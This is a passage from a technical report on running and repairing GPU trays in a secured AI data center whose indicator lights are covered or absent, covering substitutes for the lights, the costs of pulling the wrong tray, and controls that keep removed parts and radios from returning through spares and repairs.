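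## Running and repairing machines that have no lights

Technicians in a large AI data center open and swap machines every day, and they rely on indicator lights for this work. The manual for one NVIDIA switch calls the lights an "important tool for hardware event notification and troubleshooting". Without them, repairs take longer and it is easier to pull out the wrong machine. A repair that uses a standard spare part can also bring back the lights, or even a radio.

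An operator who hides the lights behind solid rack doors avoids most of the extra work, since technicians can open the door and use the lights. The extra work described below applies where the operator has covered the lights or bought machines without them.

### What technicians use the lights for

A technician looking for a failed Lenovo GB300 compute tray can follow the blue identity light that a colleague has switched on, or the amber fault light. The fault light blinks for a critical event and stays on for one the machine can't recover from. Smaller lights then narrow the fault down to a drive or a network port.

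Software can replace the drive lights. For the GB200, NVIDIA has technicians find a failed cache drive with a health command or the BMC's event log, then power down the tray before pulling the drive. A site that follows this procedure doesn't need a light to show when removal is safe, but the whole tray has to stop for a drive swap. Lenovo's *Installation Guidelines* allow technicians to swap some drives while the rack is running, if the rack and the operating system support it.

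The lights on the power shelves are harder to replace, because NVIDIA's repair procedure relies on them. The shelf's management module also reports the health of each supply, so software can usually find a failed one. But if the module itself fails, staff would have to infer this from its lack of response to software, which a broken network cable would also cause. Pulling a healthy power supply by mistake is unlikely to stop the rack, because the rack needs only four of its eight shelves.

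Protection against coolant leaks doesn't depend heavily on indicator lights. According to Lenovo's *Leakage problems*, a troubleshooting page for a liquid-cooled server, the machine shuts down when it detects a leak and won't start again until someone fixes it. The light mainly helps the technician find the leak. A leak sensor with a damaged or unplugged power cable is a bigger worry, because the server then keeps running without leak protection. The monitoring software should therefore raise an alarm both when a sensor detects a leak and when it stops reporting.

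The power light also matters for safety. On Lenovo's tray it blinks green once a second when the machine is off but still has power. With the light covered, a tray that still has power looks the same as one that doesn't, so staff should treat every tray as live until they have disconnected it.

### Substitutes and how they fail

| Substitute | Main use | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Location database | Finding the rack and slot | Typing errors, or a tray moved without an update |
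| Printed labels | Confirming the tray or cable | A label falls off or stays behind after a swap |
| Handheld reader on a cable | Reading faults at the machine | The BMC is down, or the reader carries malware between machines |
| Wired display | Showing the repair job and a map of the rack | The management network is down |
| Lights that need an open door or a key | Everything the lights do now | The switch sticks, or someone leaves the key turned |

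A location database matches each machine's network name to a physical slot. NVIDIA's *Manual Addition of GB200/GB300 Rack Entries* shows how administrators can enter a rack's position by hand. Its sample command sets both coordinates to 1, so anyone who pastes it unchanged will probably record the wrong position.

The management cables can provide a second record of each tray's position. On the GB200 rack, each tray's BMC connects to a switch in the same rack. If staff always plug the trays into the switch ports in order, software can compare the port numbers with the database every night and flag any tray that seems to have moved.

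Labels need no power or network, so staff can still read them during an outage. Each tray should have its serial number on the front as a barcode, and each cable should have a label at both ends. If two people take two minutes to check and label each tray, a fleet of 20,000 trays takes about 1,300 staff hours, or $130,000 at $100 an hour. The barcode scanners should have cables, because many cordless ones use Bluetooth.

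Lenovo's *Troubleshooting by system LEDs and diagnostics display* describes a handset, already available for some servers, that plugs into the server and shows its errors, firmware and network information. Technicians can use it to confirm that they are at the right machine, because the information comes from the server it is plugged into. Each enclave should have its own handsets, since a shared one could carry malicious code between networks, as a USB drive can.

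These tools don't work when the BMC is down or unreachable. *From ASIC to Fleet* (Gupta, Duyck and colleagues, 2026) describes a network card failure at Meta that made a BMC unreachable until someone removed the sled, a tray holding several servers, from the rack. A printed map in each rack is a cheap backup.

Lenovo also describes a display panel fixed to the front of a server, which has the same drawback as Dell's LCD cover. One screen per aisle, placed where cameras can't see it, is a better choice.

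No manufacturer appears to sell a GPU rack with lights that work only when the door is open or a key is turned. A buyer who commissions one should check that the switch cuts power to the lights instead of only sending a signal to the firmware. An opaque flap over the lights serves much the same purpose without wiring. Technicians lift it during a repair, but they have to remember to close it afterward.

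### Pulling the wrong tray

Removing a compute tray is a lot of work. According to Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray*, trained technicians power off the tray, disconnect it, slide it out and place it on a lift. They then blow out the coolant with compressed air for about five minutes and fill the tray with nitrogen before returning it to the manufacturer. If they remove the wrong tray, they may not notice until the faulty one causes trouble again.

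The larger cost is to the training job. In conventional training, one failed server stops every GPU on the job. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a restart at that scale takes up to ten minutes. On the earlier assumptions of $3 million a rack and a five-year life, ten minutes of the whole fleet's time is worth about $12,700. The job also loses any work done since its last save.

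Diagnosis software sometimes picks the wrong machine. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 faults to test Meta's diagnosis tool, which identified the right server in 97.8 percent of cases. In the rest, the right server was on a short list of candidates. A fault light can help the technician choose between the candidates. Without one, the repair ticket needs to include more evidence. Meta's system for its own network cards automatically collects logs from the server and the BMC and attaches them to the ticket.

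A simple test can prevent most removals of the wrong tray. Before powering anything off, the technician unplugs the tray's management network cable while a colleague watches the monitoring screen. If the expected machine shows as offline, the tray is the right one. If another machine does, the technician plugs the cable back in. The training job continues during the test because this cable carries only management traffic. The test doesn't work if the BMC is already unreachable, so two people should then check the serial number.

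### What the extra work costs

Operators of large clusters report failures in different ways, so the number of repairs on 20,000 trays is uncertain. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on a job with about 32,000 GPUs, and attribute 78 percent of the interruptions to hardware. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), which covers the training of a small language model, gives a daily hardware failure rate of 0.1 percent, presumably per server. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that about 2 percent of servers crashed each month over two years, and 5 percent in the worst case.

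The table applies these rates to the fleet and assumes that each repair takes two people an extra ten minutes without lights.

| Source of the rate | Repairs a year | Extra staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues | 13,100 | 4,400 |
| *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* | 7,300 | 2,400 |
| *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* | 4,800 | 1,600 |

The extra work would therefore take one to two and a half full-time staff and cost $160,000 to $440,000 a year. Each additional minute per repair would add 160 to 440 hours of work a year.

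The highest estimate is probably too high, because an interruption doesn't always lead to a repair. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to just seven servers. Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin (2026) describe a repair process in *AIReSim*, a simulator of failures in AI clusters. Most failed servers in that process go through automated repair first, and technicians get only the ones that automation can't fix.

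The crash rate also depends on the number of GPUs per server. *InfiniteHBD* (2025) reports that on average 3.83 percent of the eight-GPU servers in one cluster were faulty at any time, and converts this to 1.93 percent for servers with four GPUs, as in a GB200 tray. IBM's servers had eight GPUs, so its crash rate may overstate the rate for trays by about a factor of two. However, IBM's figures come from older hardware.

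Cable faults add little. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites an Alibaba figure that 0.057 percent of links between servers and switches fail each month. At that rate, the four fastest ports on every tray would have about 550 link failures a year in total.

Mistakes could cost more than the extra labor. There seem to be no published figures on how often technicians pull the wrong tray. If it happened in one repair in 100, there would be 131 mistakes a year at the highest repair rate. If each one forced a full restart of a job that uses the whole fleet, they would cost about $1.7 million. A method developed by Salpekar and colleagues restarts only part of the job and cuts the stall to three minutes, which would reduce the cost to about $500,000. At Meta's rate, the fleet would already have about 16,800 interruptions a year, so the mistakes would increase that number by less than 1 percent.

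The ten minutes hardly affect how long a machine is out of service. According to *SIGMA* (2025), which describes a training system on new hardware, repair times depend mainly on when outside companies can service the accelerators.

Lights are most useful in the first months, when machines fail most often. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* gives an initial failure rate of 2 percent a day, which would mean 400 failures a day on 20,000 trays. A month at that rate would produce almost as many repairs as a year at Meta's rate. An operator should therefore leave the lights uncovered while testing new machines, and cover them before any model or key enters the hall. This is impossible with trays built without lights.

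Covering the lights only on 500 enclave trays adds little work for an operator. Even at Meta's rate, these trays would need about 330 repairs and 110 extra staff hours a year.

### How removed parts come back

Removed components are most likely to get back into a machine through spare parts. A replacement from ordinary stock is the standard version, so a buyer with altered parts has to arrange altered spares too. For the GB200, NVIDIA lets customers replace power supplies, their management modules and cache drives, and tells them to use only replacements that it supplies. NVIDIA's service instructions for the DGX B300 list more parts, including fans and memory. Lenovo's customers look up spare parts by serial number, and they should check that the list for their own machines shows the altered versions.

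Servers can also come back from repair with different parts. IBM's vendor fixed or replaced most systems with failed GPU boards, so a machine that leaves for repair should count as a new machine when it returns.

Updates and resets can restore default settings. Lenovo warns that replacing a part may require a firmware update, and NVIDIA includes an update in its instructions for power supplies. Dell's iDRAC9 manual has separate procedures for resetting the controller to factory defaults and to custom defaults. A factory reset would presumably turn the front USB port back on, since the BMC leaves it on by default. Operators should test whether the custom reset preserves their settings.

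An update to one part can also change another. Gupta and colleagues describe a driver update at Meta that overwrote settings in the network cards of tens of thousands of machines. Restarting the machines and returning to the old software didn't fix the problem, and staff spent weeks repairing the machines one by one. Operators therefore shouldn't assume that a setting survives an update, though this incident didn't involve radios.

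Repair equipment can contain radios. Lenovo's tool list for the GB300 rack includes a cordless pump, and some cordless tools have Bluetooth so that owners can track them. Cable testers, service laptops and loaned servers may have radios too. A technician could follow every rule about the servers and still bring several transmitters into the hall.

### Controlling spares and repairs

**A separate stock of spares** should contain only parts that staff have inspected on arrival. Staff record each part's serial number and lock it in a store that two people have to open. Since NVIDIA insists on its own replacements, the operator needs to order these spares before anything fails.

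The number of spare trays an enclave needs depends on how long repairs take. If a failed tray is away for four weeks, an enclave of 500 trays would need about 14 spares at IBM's rate, or about 34 at Meta's, to have enough 95 percent of the time. At up to $167,000 each, the spares would cost as much as $2.3 million at IBM's rate and $5.7 million at Meta's. They would equal 3 to 7 percent of the enclave's trays, compared with the 10 percent that IBM keeps as a buffer. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of failures in a large research system, projects that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent.

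An enclave can keep inspected spare trays powered on in its racks, so nobody has to carry in a new tray during an outage. Pattabiraman and colleagues describe clusters that keep extra servers powered on to replace failed ones. Ordinary trays from the rest of the fleet are a worse choice for spares because they have run code that is less trusted.

NVIDIA's procedure for a failed cache drive ends with returning it, but in an enclave the drive may contain part of a model. The operator should negotiate the right to keep and destroy failed drives.

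**Staff should check a machine after anyone opens, resets or updates it.** They compare the new part's number with the approved list, photograph the inside before closing the lid, and look for uncovered lights with the hall dark. They also repeat the device query and compare the settings with an approved copy. NVIDIA recommends a stress test of about 20 minutes after servicing, and most of this work fits into that time. The person who did the repair shouldn't be the only one who checks the machine.

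If the check takes two people 15 minutes, it adds about 160 staff hours a year for the enclave trays at Meta's repair rate, or 6,500 for the whole fleet. On the ordinary fleet, the operator can reduce the hours by checking only the part number and software results, unless the repair involved a card or board that could include a radio.

**Periodic re-inspection** can catch what these checks miss. Suppose one repair in 100 brings back an excluded part and nobody notices. At Meta's rate, up to 131 trays would contain such a part after a year. Inspectors who opened 300 trays chosen at random from the whole fleet would have about an 86 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Choosing the 300 from the repair log instead would raise the chance to about 95 percent. Some of the sample should still come from the whole fleet, because a dishonest technician can leave a repair out of the log.

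A log of exceptions covers equipment that breaks the rules for a good reason, such as a loaned cable tester with Bluetooth or a standard drive fitted during a shortage. Each entry needs the serial number, the reason, the name of the person who approved it and an end date. Staff can compare the log with radio scans and look for any transmitters that aren't listed. When an exception reaches its end date, somebody has to go to the machine and confirm that the part is gone.
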